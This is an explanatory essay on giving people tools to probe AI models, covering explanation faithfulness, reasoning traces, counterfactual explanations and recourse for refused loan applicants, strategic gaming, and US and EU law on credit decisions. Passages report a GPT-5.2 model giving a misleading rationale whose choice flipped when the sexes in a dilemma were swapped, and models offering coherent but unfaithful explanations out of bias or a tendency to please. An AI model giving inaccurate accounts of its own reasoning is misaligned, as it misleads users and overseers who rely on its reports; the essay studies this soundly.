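# Should end users be given tools to probe the reasoning of the models they rely on?

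## What it means to let users probe a model, and the case for and against

An AI model turns an input, such as a question or a loan application, into an output, such as advice or a credit score. Many widely used models are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and work in ways that even their developers can only partly describe. The field of explainable AI develops methods for showing how a model reached a given output. It goes back at least to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a built-in explanation component, and has served specialists for most of its history. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which drew on interviews, found that engineers and data scientists used such methods to check models before release, and that few organisations passed the explanations on to the public.

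Chatbots now let anyone ask a model a question and act on the reply, and many display some text about how they reached it. A probing tool is anything that lets a person inspect or question how a model reached an output, from a "why?" typed into a chat window to a panel of measurements from inside the network. Whether ordinary people should have such tools depends partly on what rights they have and partly on whether the tools work.

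Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city. She types in her savings, her mother's health and the salary on offer, and the chatbot recommends going. She is free to ignore the advice, but she has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose also that a bank refuses a plumber a loan because a scoring model put him below its cut-off. He never used the model, may not know that one exists, and cannot ignore its output. He wants to learn what would have to change for him to get the loan, or to show someone at the bank that the score is wrong.

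The bookkeeper is an end user, a person who relies on a model's output. The plumber is a decision subject, a person about whom someone makes a decision with a model's help. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), direct users need to form appropriate trust, while affected people need to seek recourse or contest the decision. The bookkeeper aims for appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. She risks overreliance, which means accepting wrong output. For the plumber, recourse means being able to turn the refusal into an approval by steps open to him, and contestability means being able to challenge the refusal before someone who can change it.

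Most legal rights to an explanation belong to people in the plumber's position, while most of the new tools are for people in the bookkeeper's, so a court victory for a loan applicant is weak evidence about what a chatbot should display. Both roles can also occur in a single transaction. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who takes clinical notes with a language model. The physician is the end user, but the patient, who never uses the model, is affected by any mistake.

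The bookkeeper is not an unusual case. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied people who bring personal questions to chatbots, including requests to judge whether they were right or decide what they should do. Asked what they gained, 83% of participants picked new perspectives and 77% picked a plan for their next steps. Asked why they used a chatbot, 81% said it was available when they needed it and 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person. People who come for convenience may not spend long inspecting the answer.

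### Five ways to probe

The shallowest way to probe a model is to ask it why it gave an answer. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites an engineering standard, IEEE P7001, which recognises that end users may want plain-language answers to "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if ...?". A chatbot can nearly always reply to the "why" question, but it generates that reply in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reply reflects the computation behind the original answer.

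An explanation is faithful when it reports the factors that produced the output. It can be plausible without being faithful. If the answer is bad, a faithful explanation helps show why. In the plumber's case, a faithful explanation would show why the system denied him credit, not why he might fail to repay.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way to measure this. An observer sees a model's answer to one case, say a patient's profile, and has to predict its answer to a similar case, which usually differs in one or two features. If the model's explanation is faithful, reading it should improve the prediction. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

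score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who predicts correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it has gained 9 of the 30 points available, a score of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own answers beat other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger, so a model seems to have some information about itself that outsiders lack. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The observers were themselves language models, and the tasks were two-way choices about short descriptions, so the results don't show how much a bookkeeper would gain from the same explanations.

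*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a model may give a coherent but misleading rationale because of bias or a tendency to please the user. It also argues that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit this kind of explanation.

Users can probe more deeply by reading the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. The model draws on this text as it continues, so the trace is part of the process and not just a later report, though other parts of the process may not be written down. Many chatbots instead show a reasoning summary, a shorter text that another model usually writes. Their developers hide the raw trace for reasons that include preventing misuse and copying.

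A person can also test a model without relying on its account of itself, by changing something in the input and seeing whether the output changes. This is how Mayne and colleagues found a misleading explanation from GPT-5.2. They gave it a dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The bookkeeper could do something similar without special software by leaving out her mother's illness, asking again in a fresh chat and comparing the answers. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers may differ only by chance. The plumber cannot rerun the bank's model, but the bank can, and it can give him a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the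 output to change.

Viewing internal readings means looking at activations, the numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. These activations change with every input, while the model's weights are fixed by training and stay the same for every user. Raw activations are very hard to interpret, so researchers train simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read one property from them, such as the model's estimate of the user's age. A dashboard can then show that property as a bar or a percentage. The reading is evidence that the network holds the information, but it doesn't show whether the information affected the answer.

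Altering internal states addresses that gap. For example, the tool shifts the activations towards "younger user", and the person sees whether the advice changes. This is the deepest form of probing and requires the most cooperation, because only someone who runs the model can access its activations.

### The case for access

The argument for giving people these tools has three premises:

1. People who act on a model's output, or whom others judge by it, bear the consequences.
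2. Without a view of how the output came about, they can neither contest it nor tell how far to trust it.
3. Probing tools supply that view.

If all three hold, a company that withholds the tools leaves people exposed to risks they could otherwise manage. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) applies this criticism to companies that show only a cleaned-up summary of the reasoning. It argues that this choice is more than technical because it determines whether the people who depend on a model can interpret it.

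Few would dispute the claim about consequences. The claim about blindness is too strong, because people trust thermometers and most medicines on their track record without knowing how they work. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that an account of how a model works may be irrelevant where errors matter little or only predictive performance counts. But nobody keeps a track record for advice about this job and this mother. A good average wouldn't help the plumber either, because his complaint is about his own file, and he needs something specific to deny in order to contest the decision.

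It is less obvious that the people who bear the consequences must do the probing themselves. An auditor has more time and skill. Among the uses Mittelstadt lists for explanations, debugging and detecting bias don't require the public to do the probing, but exercising one's own legal rights does. Inspecting a model also can't provide all the relevant information. *Information That Matters* (2024), which catalogued what novices need to know about algorithmic decisions that could affect them, points to the relevance of information about intention, and a bank's purpose in using a score can't be found by inspecting the model that produces it.

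The remaining claim, that the tools supply what people lack, is empirical, and it draws most of the opposition.

### The case against

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, collected ways in which explanations go wrong, with credit scoring as their main example. Their list and some recent experiments support an argument with four premises:

1. The display may be false.
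2. People may misread it even when it is true.
3. It may soothe them without cause.
4. It may be useful to attackers.

The conclusion is that a poor tool can leave people worse off than no tool.

A bank can mislead a rejected loan applicant with a false explanation or, more subtly, with a true one that leaves something out. It might cite unstable employment when its model doesn't use employment data. Or it might truthfully tell a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request, without disclosing that the model would have approved her had she been a man. She could not tell from the bank's letter that anything was missing.

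Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) give the most striking evidence of misreading in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took reasoning traces for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed its meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. They then asked 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to pick the influential sentence out of four. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. In one problem about a runner, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was a filler sentence in which the model proposed to go step by step, even though another option was an earlier sentence that gave the distance.

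The task is narrow. A reader can notice an error about her salary in a trace without knowing which sentence influenced which. But the result does undermine the natural habit of reading a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

False reassurance is a rise in trust that the information shown does not justify. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people describe a bad habit and a painful feeling to a chatbot. For five seconds before the advice appeared, some participants saw a "thinking" pane with a statement about offering empathy, some saw one about relying on evidence and expertise, and some saw no pane. The researchers generated the advice with the same prompting in every condition. Participants described the empathic version as warm and caring, the expert version as trustworthy and competent, and the version with no pane as unengaging. The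 panes contained statements of good intention but no reasoning about the answer that a person could check.

Reassurance may also lead users to stop asking questions too soon. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants wanted to see explanations and sources, and were less likely to ask a follow-up question when they got them. The explanation may have already answered their question, or it may equally have reassured them when they should have stayed doubtful.

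Explanations can help attackers. Martens and colleagues imagine a card company that tells customers exactly why it flagged a payment, such as a round amount or a foreign transfer too soon after a purchase at home. Fraudsters would then learn to avoid round amounts and space out their transfers. Repeated explanations can also expose people whose records were used to train the model, or let a competitor reconstruct it.

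The four dangers vary across the five ways of probing. Asking the model why is the most open to false answers, but usually reveals little. Changing an input shows the model's actual behaviour, which leaves no room for an invented explanation, but repeating the experiment many times will reveal a bank's cut-off. To some extent, the tools that represent the model faithfully are also the ones that disclose what its owner wants kept private. Martens and colleagues themselves say that explanations can be vital, and object to using them indiscriminately.

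### Four tests

Supporters and opponents thus disagree more about what particular tools do than about what people deserve. Four questions make that disagreement concrete, and they apply equally to a letter from a bank and a dashboard beside a chat window.

1. Does the display report what drove the output? This is the test of faithfulness. A convincing display can fail it.
2. Can a layperson read it? The measure is what people without training correctly infer. Their own sense of having understood does not count.
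3. Does it improve what people do? For an end user, improvement means more appropriate reliance. For a decision subject, it means recourse or a successful challenge. Higher trust or satisfaction is no evidence either way.
4. What does it give away? The answer may be other people's data, a trade secret or a recipe for gaming the system, and the loss has to be set against what the person gains.

A tool can pass one test and fail another. For example, Levy and colleagues used traces that the models themselves had generated, but readers still could not tell which sentences had mattered.

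### What people have asked for

People say they want explanations for decisions made about them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. It found that 62% thought an explanation should always accompany an automated decision, while only 8% put accuracy above explanation. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% chose procedures for appeal and 61% chose information about how a system had reached decisions about them. Some of this demand is for a person rather than a tool, since 37% thought humans should make such decisions. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, so many people in the plumber's position would not know there was anything to ask about.

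Chatbot users sound less interested. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the risks that people reported in 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Problems with explainability made up 1.23% of the reports, while failures of reliability, such as wrong answers, averaged about 61% across the chatbots. Explanations often became important only when the stakes were high. One user guessed that the average person wants a summary rather than the full reasoning, and another preferred not to know what the chatbot really was.

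It is easy to read too much into the 1.23%, because it counts complaints, which are a poor guide to what people would use if they had it. A separate category for accountability and transparency drew about 16%, and someone angry that a model confidently stated something false might well welcome a way to catch the next falsehood, even if they wouldn't call that explainability.

People who have seen a model's reasoning differ on how they want it shown. For *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,206 sessions in which American crowd workers chatted with one of six models and then gave an interview. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, displayed its reasoning trace. Some participants liked seeing the trace or asked for one, while others wanted it to be optional. Enthusiasts have been more insistent. When OpenAI expanded the reasoning summary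 in ChatGPT in early 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quoted users who complained that it was still only a summary.

*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) touches on the bookkeeper's situation. It describes a trial of Hippo, a prototype that lays out a model's reasoning as a tree that people can inspect and edit. One participant had always wanted to edit the reasoning chain. Others saw no need to look at the steps, and one thought it impractical to read them for every question. Yet most said they would want to double-check the reasoning if they were asking for advice for themselves.

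## A refused loan: being told what would have changed the decision

A bank that refuses the plumber could send him a counterfactual explanation, naming a change in his circumstances that would have led to approval.

Suppose the lender computes

score = 2I + 3Y − 4D

and approves anyone who reaches 10. I is yearly income in tens of thousands of euros, Y is years in the current job, and D is debt in tens of thousands of euros. The plumber earns €30,000, started his job a year ago and owes €10,000, so he scores 6 + 3 − 4 = 5. Real credit models use many more facts and often combine them in more complicated ways, but this rule is enough to show how the advice works and how it goes wrong.

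| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Refused |
| Clear the debt | 9 | Refused |
| Two more years in the same job | 11 | Approved |
| A raise to €55,000 in the same job | 10 | Approved |
| Clear the debt and stay one more year | 12 | Approved |

### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations tell people what would have changed the outcome of every automated decision. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time. They argued that explanations can do this without requiring a layperson to follow the model's internal logic. They read the EU's data protection law as containing no binding right to an explanation, though the EU's highest court has since accepted counterfactual information as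 a way of explaining a decision.

To find a counterfactual, a computer solves this problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the list of the applicant's actual facts, and x′ is an altered version of that list. f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The squared term is zero when these two outputs match and grows as they move apart. d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual facts and the altered ones, and λ sets how heavily a missed target counts. The computer searches for the best x′, then raises λ and searches again, until the output is close enough to y′. The search changes only the applicant's data and keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit people's data.

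The result depends on how the computer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k

where x_k is the applicant's value for feature k, such as income, and x′_k is the altered value. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between one person's value and the median in the lender's data. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute gaps also favours answers that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

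If the typical gap is €10,000 for income, two years for time in the job and €5,000 for debt, the raise to €55,000 is 2.5 units away and two more years in the job are 1 unit away. So the bank would tell the plumber in its letter that he would have got the loan with three years in his job.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. The first answers included fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. After they restricted race to those two values, the counterfactuals for black students always included a change of race to white, which was good evidence of bias. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race.

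A letter that doesn't mention race is therefore not evidence that race played no part. The plumber's letter would also be correct without mentioning that he lost four points because of his debt.

### From explanation to recourse

The nearest approved version of an applicant may also be one he can't become, such as a younger man. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restricted the search to changes that are open to the person:

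minimise cost(a; x)
subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

As before, x is the list of his facts, and a is a list of changes to them. The function cost(a; x) measures how hard those changes are for someone who starts from x, and f(x + a) = +1 means that the model approves him once he has made them. The list a must come from A(x), the set of changes he can actually make. This set excludes negative debt and a shorter work history, and it also excludes the raise to €55,000 if nobody in his town pays a plumber that much. The software can repeat the search to produce what Ustun and colleagues call a flipset, a list of alternative changes that would each be enough for approval.

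If no permitted change would lead to approval, the software proves it. Most explanation methods can't do this, because a change may exist even when they fail to find one. The proof applies to linear models, which, like the lender's rule, add up weighted facts. For other models, a simplified local version of the model may reveal useful changes but can't prove that there are none.

Ustun and colleagues used this to audit credit models built on archived data. On a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained several models that differed in how strongly training discouraged the use of many features. Accuracy hardly varied, but some models gave everyone recourse and others didn't. Among people who had recourse, the median shift required in at least one feature rose from 20 to 39 percentiles. The rest had no recourse because one feature recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted. They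 would have had recourse if it had recorded only whether they had defaulted *recently*.

In another dataset, the researchers left people under 35 out of the training data to mimic young people's thin credit histories. The median cost for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 when the training data included them.

All of this happened with simple models whose weights could all be inspected. A customer with an old default could have read and understood the whole rule and still had no way to get credit. The argument that access gives applicants recourse therefore depends partly on how lenders build their models, since no display can help applicants get credit under a rule that gives them no way to qualify.

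### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists what must be true for this kind of advice to be useful. A change in a recorded fact must correspond to something a person can do. The lender must be able to judge from its data how large each change is. The loan must be separable from the rest of the person's life. The model must be stable, never penalise a step in the recommended direction, and give only a yes or a no.

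Suppose the plumber follows the advice to earn €55,000 by moving to a firm that pays that much. His years in the job go back to zero, and he scores 11 + 0 − 4 = 7. At the new firm he would need €70,000. If he had stayed for another year, a raise to €40,000 would have been enough. The letter was still true, because Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual with everything else held constant, but people can rarely do that in practice.

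Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, showed that a counterfactual generally works as a plan only if the recommended changes don't affect the model's other inputs. Advice that ignores such effects can also be more demanding than necessary. In their example, an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in savings learns that a salary of $100,000 would have got her the loan. If people in her position save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 would be enough, because her savings would rise as well.

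Their remedy is to account for each action's side effects when searching for the easiest one. This requires a causal model of the applicant's life. Their method assumes that the model is complete, but no lender has a complete one. Ustun and colleagues more modestly suggest listing the features that must not change, or recommending slightly more than the minimum change as a buffer. Telling the plumber not to change jobs would have prevented his mistake.

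The assumption about scale fails just as easily. Suppose a second lender has the same rule but different customers, whose income typically varies by €20,000 and whose time in the job typically varies by one year. The raise is now 1.25 units away and the two years are 2 units away, so this lender would advise the same plumber to earn more. Barocas and colleagues would rather measure distance by how much money, time or effort a change requires of the applicant, but they point out that this differs from person to person and that people may struggle to put it into words.

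Advice on getting a loan may conflict with the applicant's other needs. If he wants a new job for its health insurance, he shouldn't stay in his current one because a lender told him that longer service would help. A lender that knew about his health, family and plans could give better advice, but he would have to give up his privacy to get it. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, that would oblige the lender to advise in the applicant's interest. The lender could instead offer several ways to qualify, or a simulator in which he can try out changes, as some credit companies already do, so that he can apply knowledge the lender lacks.

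The drawback is that this reveals a lot about the rule. The plumber would be exactly on the borderline with €55,000, one year and his present debt; with €40,000, two years and the same debt; or with €35,000, one year and no debt. Anyone who knows these three cases, and knows that the rule is a weighted sum, can work out the relative weights.

A stable lending rule matters most to applicants who need time to make the suggested change. Suppose the plumber stays in his job for two years and reaches 11, but the lender has meanwhile raised the bar to 12. The lender refuses him again, even though he did what the letter said. Lenders routinely retrain their models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier advice. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a person who makes the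 change gets the loan even if the current model would reject them. This seems fair to the applicant, though a lender would reasonably want the promise to expire. A buffer above the original bar also helps, since clearing the debt and staying one more year would have brought him to 12, enough even under the new rule.

A model that learns from data may also give higher scores to people with two to four years in a job and lower scores after five. An applicant advised to stay longer in a job could then stay too long. Lenders can prevent this by constraining the model during training so that increasing a favourable factor, such as time in a job, never lowers the score. Loans also come at different interest rates, so a letter about how to qualify for a high-rate loan may be useless to someone who wants a low-rate one, and the lender may be tempted to pick the rate that earns it the most. Letting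 the applicant name the rate would address both problems.

These replies improve the advice but don't make it complete. Barocas and colleagues want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate their explanations. That seems right, since two methods, both used honestly, can produce different advice for the same man.

### When people act on a disclosed rule

Lenders also worry about gaming. The plumber could clear his recorded debt with an unrecorded loan from his brother. He would then reach 10 with a raise of €5,000, although he would owe as much as before.

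*Strategic Classification* (2015) models this worry as a game with two players. One publishes a decision rule, and the other spends money or effort changing the features the rule uses to get a better result. The paper argues that secrecy is not a robust defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its results. It looks instead for rules that stay accurate when people know them and respond.

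Early work of this kind treated every response as manipulation, which is unfair to someone who pays off a debt. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguished effort that raises the quality the evaluator cares about from effort that raises only the measurement, and worked out when a rule can draw people towards the former. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction causal. In their model, a person with features x chooses the action a that maximises

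f(x + a) − c(a; x)

the benefit of the new classification minus the cost of the action. A rule encourages improvement if people's true quality is higher on average after they respond than it was before. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

By this definition, an honest act can be gaming. If staying in a job makes a person's finances steadier, the plumber's two extra years make him a better borrower. But if steady people just tend to keep their jobs, those years raise his score without changing his ability to repay, even though he has deceived nobody. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a rule to encourage improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome. A lender that has only correlations can't tell whether its letters will lead to improvement or gaming.

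An example from Ustun and colleagues shows how bad advice based on correlations can be. The changes their software listed for one 28-year-old included making one payment 60 to 89 days late, up from none. Even advice that looks sensible can harm people if it gets them a loan they can't repay. Ustun and colleagues suggest keeping only the changes that probably improve repayment as well as the score.

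*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites an earlier result that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. It argues that even when this condition isn't met, a decision-maker can encourage improvement in the long run by classifying people repeatedly and moving them up or down between levels. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that expects gaming sets a stricter threshold, which encourages people to improve instead. That may be good for the firm's loan book, but to the plumber it looks like the threshold that moved from 10 to 12.

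The lender can also account for manipulation when it builds the rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders score people by how they use their phones. The researchers gave 1,557 people an app that imitated such a lender and paid them based on their phone use. They estimated how hard different behaviours were to manipulate and designed decision rules to withstand manipulation.

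The risk of gaming is therefore a better argument against some disclosures than against disclosure in general. Applicants who are told that a particular phone habit raises their score may fake the habit, but telling them that debt lowers it mostly encourages them to pay off debt, as long as the lender can see what they owe.

### Why a lender would offer a way back

Much of this research concerns hypothetical loans. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) observed that the field's favourite example, a bank that tells a refused applicant how to qualify, did not seem to exist outside the literature. It also noted that there seemed to be no public dataset of real recourse.

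Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, describe Path to Apple Card, a programme that Apple invites some people to join after refusing them a credit card. It sets each person steps such as paying on time or reducing debt. One applicant had to pay off an old card and cut card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. Apple reported in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had completed the programme and got the card. The figure shows that recourse can work on a large scale, but not how many people tried and failed or how many would have qualified later anyway.

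Apple doesn't invite everyone, and Olckers and Walsh explain why a lender might not. In their model, completing the steps makes an applicant more valuable to the lender. It also screens applicants, because those who would be profitable find the steps no harder on average, and often easier, than others do. If the steps don't make up for the loss on a bad borrower and don't keep out all bad borrowers, the lender does best to refuse applicants with low scores, offer the steps to those with middling scores and accept those with high scores.

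The middling range extends to both sides of the old cut-off. With a cut-off of 10, the lender might start to offer recourse to everyone from 8 to 12. An applicant with 9 would gain a chance of a loan. One with 11, whom the lender would previously have accepted at once, would have to spend months proving himself. The plumber, with 5, would still get no recourse. So lenders' self-interest wouldn't be enough to secure a right to recourse for everyone, and voluntary recourse can leave some applicants worse off.

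### What American lenders have to say

For decades, US law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must send an adverse action notice with the specific principal reasons, in practice usually no more than four. Barocas and colleagues quote the regulation's sample reasons, which include "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

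Unlike a counterfactual, these reasons don't tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. One method in the official commentary compares him with people who scored at or just above the minimum, and picks the factors on which he falls furthest short. Suppose those people average €40,000 in income, two years in the job and €10,000 of debt. The plumber is three points behind them on years, two behind on income and level on debt. His notice would cite length of employment first and income second. It wouldn't tell him that two more years would be enough, and the commentary doesn't require the lender to say whether his time in the job was too long or too short. The notice wouldn't mention debt, although paying it off may be his quickest way to qualify.

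Still, the notice may help him dispute the decision in a way that a counterfactual would not. It lists what counted most heavily against him, whereas a counterfactual gives the easiest change that would have reversed the decision and may leave out the main objection. If the notice cites length of employment and he has really worked there for three years, he can point out the error, and correcting it brings his score to 11.

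In May 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Lenders still have this duty because Congress created it and the circular only interpreted it. But lenders and applicants have lost an official statement of how the duty applies to algorithms, which applicants could have cited.

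The rules around it were in dispute in late 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued the CFPB on 29 October for eliminating or narrowing three protections in Regulation B. In November the campaign group Better Markets criticised AI guidance from another federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, saying it ignored fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The plumber's years in the job are one such record.

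Colorado is going further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, state law will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The plumber would be able to correct errors in his file, but if the file is accurate, he would see the data behind the refusal without necessarily learning what to change.

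### How often anyone has tested this on people

Researchers have invented far more ways to generate counterfactuals than they have tested on users. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* and found that the inventors had tested 21% of them on users, and only 7% in a comparison with another method. Most of the user studies compared giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation. They usually found some benefit, though in several the counterfactuals took more mental effort or did no better than other explanations. The common belief that shorter explanations are better is also doubtful, since in one series of studies people preferred explanations that changed two or three features to those that changed one.

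The gap has a practical cause. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) points out that a realistic test needs participants who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. Researchers can't easily arrange that, so they ask volunteers to imagine it.

In the *GAM Coach* study (2023), participants played rejected loan applicants and used an interactive tool to specify which changes they could accept. Of 41 people, 33 picked plans that respected the preferences they had entered, and 8 picked the default plans. One participant thought the tool had a bug when it suggested that asking for another $13 would get the loan approved, and another was unsure what credit utilisation meant. Even a simply worded counterfactual doesn't help readers who don't understand its terms or can't believe its claim.

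Later studies mostly collect opinions. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated explanations on satisfaction and seven other qualities, including feasibility and trust. More complex explanations were not necessarily less satisfying. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people each rated 12 explanations. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) used invented loan applications with only five features to study how lay users compare routes to approval. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises the user research and reports that people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important features, especially after a refusal. But a counterfactual that doesn't fit the person's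 needs may be worse than such a list.

None of these later studies followed real refused applicants to see whether the advice got them a loan. Satisfaction with an imaginary plan is weak evidence that the plan would work. The plumber, for example, might have been very satisfied with the advice to earn €55,000 until he changed jobs. Apple's programme does count actual approvals, but it has no comparison group.

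### Whether recourse carries over to a chatbot

Counterfactuals work for text when the output is one of a few labels. An early method, which Wachter and colleagues discuss, removed words from a web page until a classifier no longer labelled it "adult". *iFlip* (2026) makes small edits to news items so that a classifier moves them from one of four categories, such as business or sport, to another. Its guidelines for participants give a simpler example, in which changing "The movie was boring" to "The movie was great" turns the predicted sentiment positive.

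It is harder to say what would have changed a chatbot's advice. The lender's rule has three inputs, and it is clear what changing one of them means. The bookkeeper's message about the job offer has no fixed list of features. Changing "my mother is ill" to "my mother is well" replaces one word but could change the whole decision, while rewording the entire message may change nothing of substance, so counting changed words would be a poor way to measure how much two messages differ. Wachter and colleagues found a similar problem with images, where changes too small for people to notice can change a classifier's answer. They warned that counterfactuals would not reliably explain decisions about such complicated data until researchers could better describe which inputs are realistic.

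The chatbot's answers are also hard to compare. "Take the job" and "take the job, but negotiate first" are different answers, and somebody has to decide whether the difference counts as a changed decision. Because a single changed reply may be due to chance, the bookkeeper would have to send each version several times. If the chatbot recommends moving in nine of ten chats when her mother is well and in three of ten when she is ill, the illness probably affects the answer.

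She also doesn't need recourse as the plumber does, because nobody has refused her anything, and she has no reason to look for wording that makes the chatbot say yes. The first of Wachter and colleagues' aims, understanding the decision, is still useful to her. If the advice stays the same when she changes the salary she enters by half, or reverses when she only rephrases the question, she has a reason to rely on it less. A tool that sent the variations and counted the answers would save her an evening of tedious work.

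Recourse would matter again if a bank used a language model to judge the plumber's written application. He would want to know what to change, and the easiest change might well be a better-worded letter. To satisfy a rule with three numbers, he at least has to pay off a debt or stay in a job. With advice about free text, he could learn to describe the same finances more attractively, which is gaming by Miller and colleagues' definition.

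## A refused phone contract in Austria: the legal right to an explanation

A letter about what to change helps the plumber only if someone is required to send it. The leading European Union case on that duty began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK. The operator refused because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's credit for other businesses, had made the assessment.

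CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had scored her. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more. In October 2019 a federal court sided with CK. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and the court found that this didn't let her understand how her score came about.

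The ruling became final but had no effect. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK challenged the city's decision before Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the explanation she had received contradicted the assessment. According to the explanation, her credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused the contract because the assessment found her unable to pay €10 a month. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, what the law required. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

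### The dispute over the text

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

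Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but neither article contains the word "explanation". Recitals form the preamble to an EU law. They guide its interpretation but don't create duties by themselves, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the right existed.
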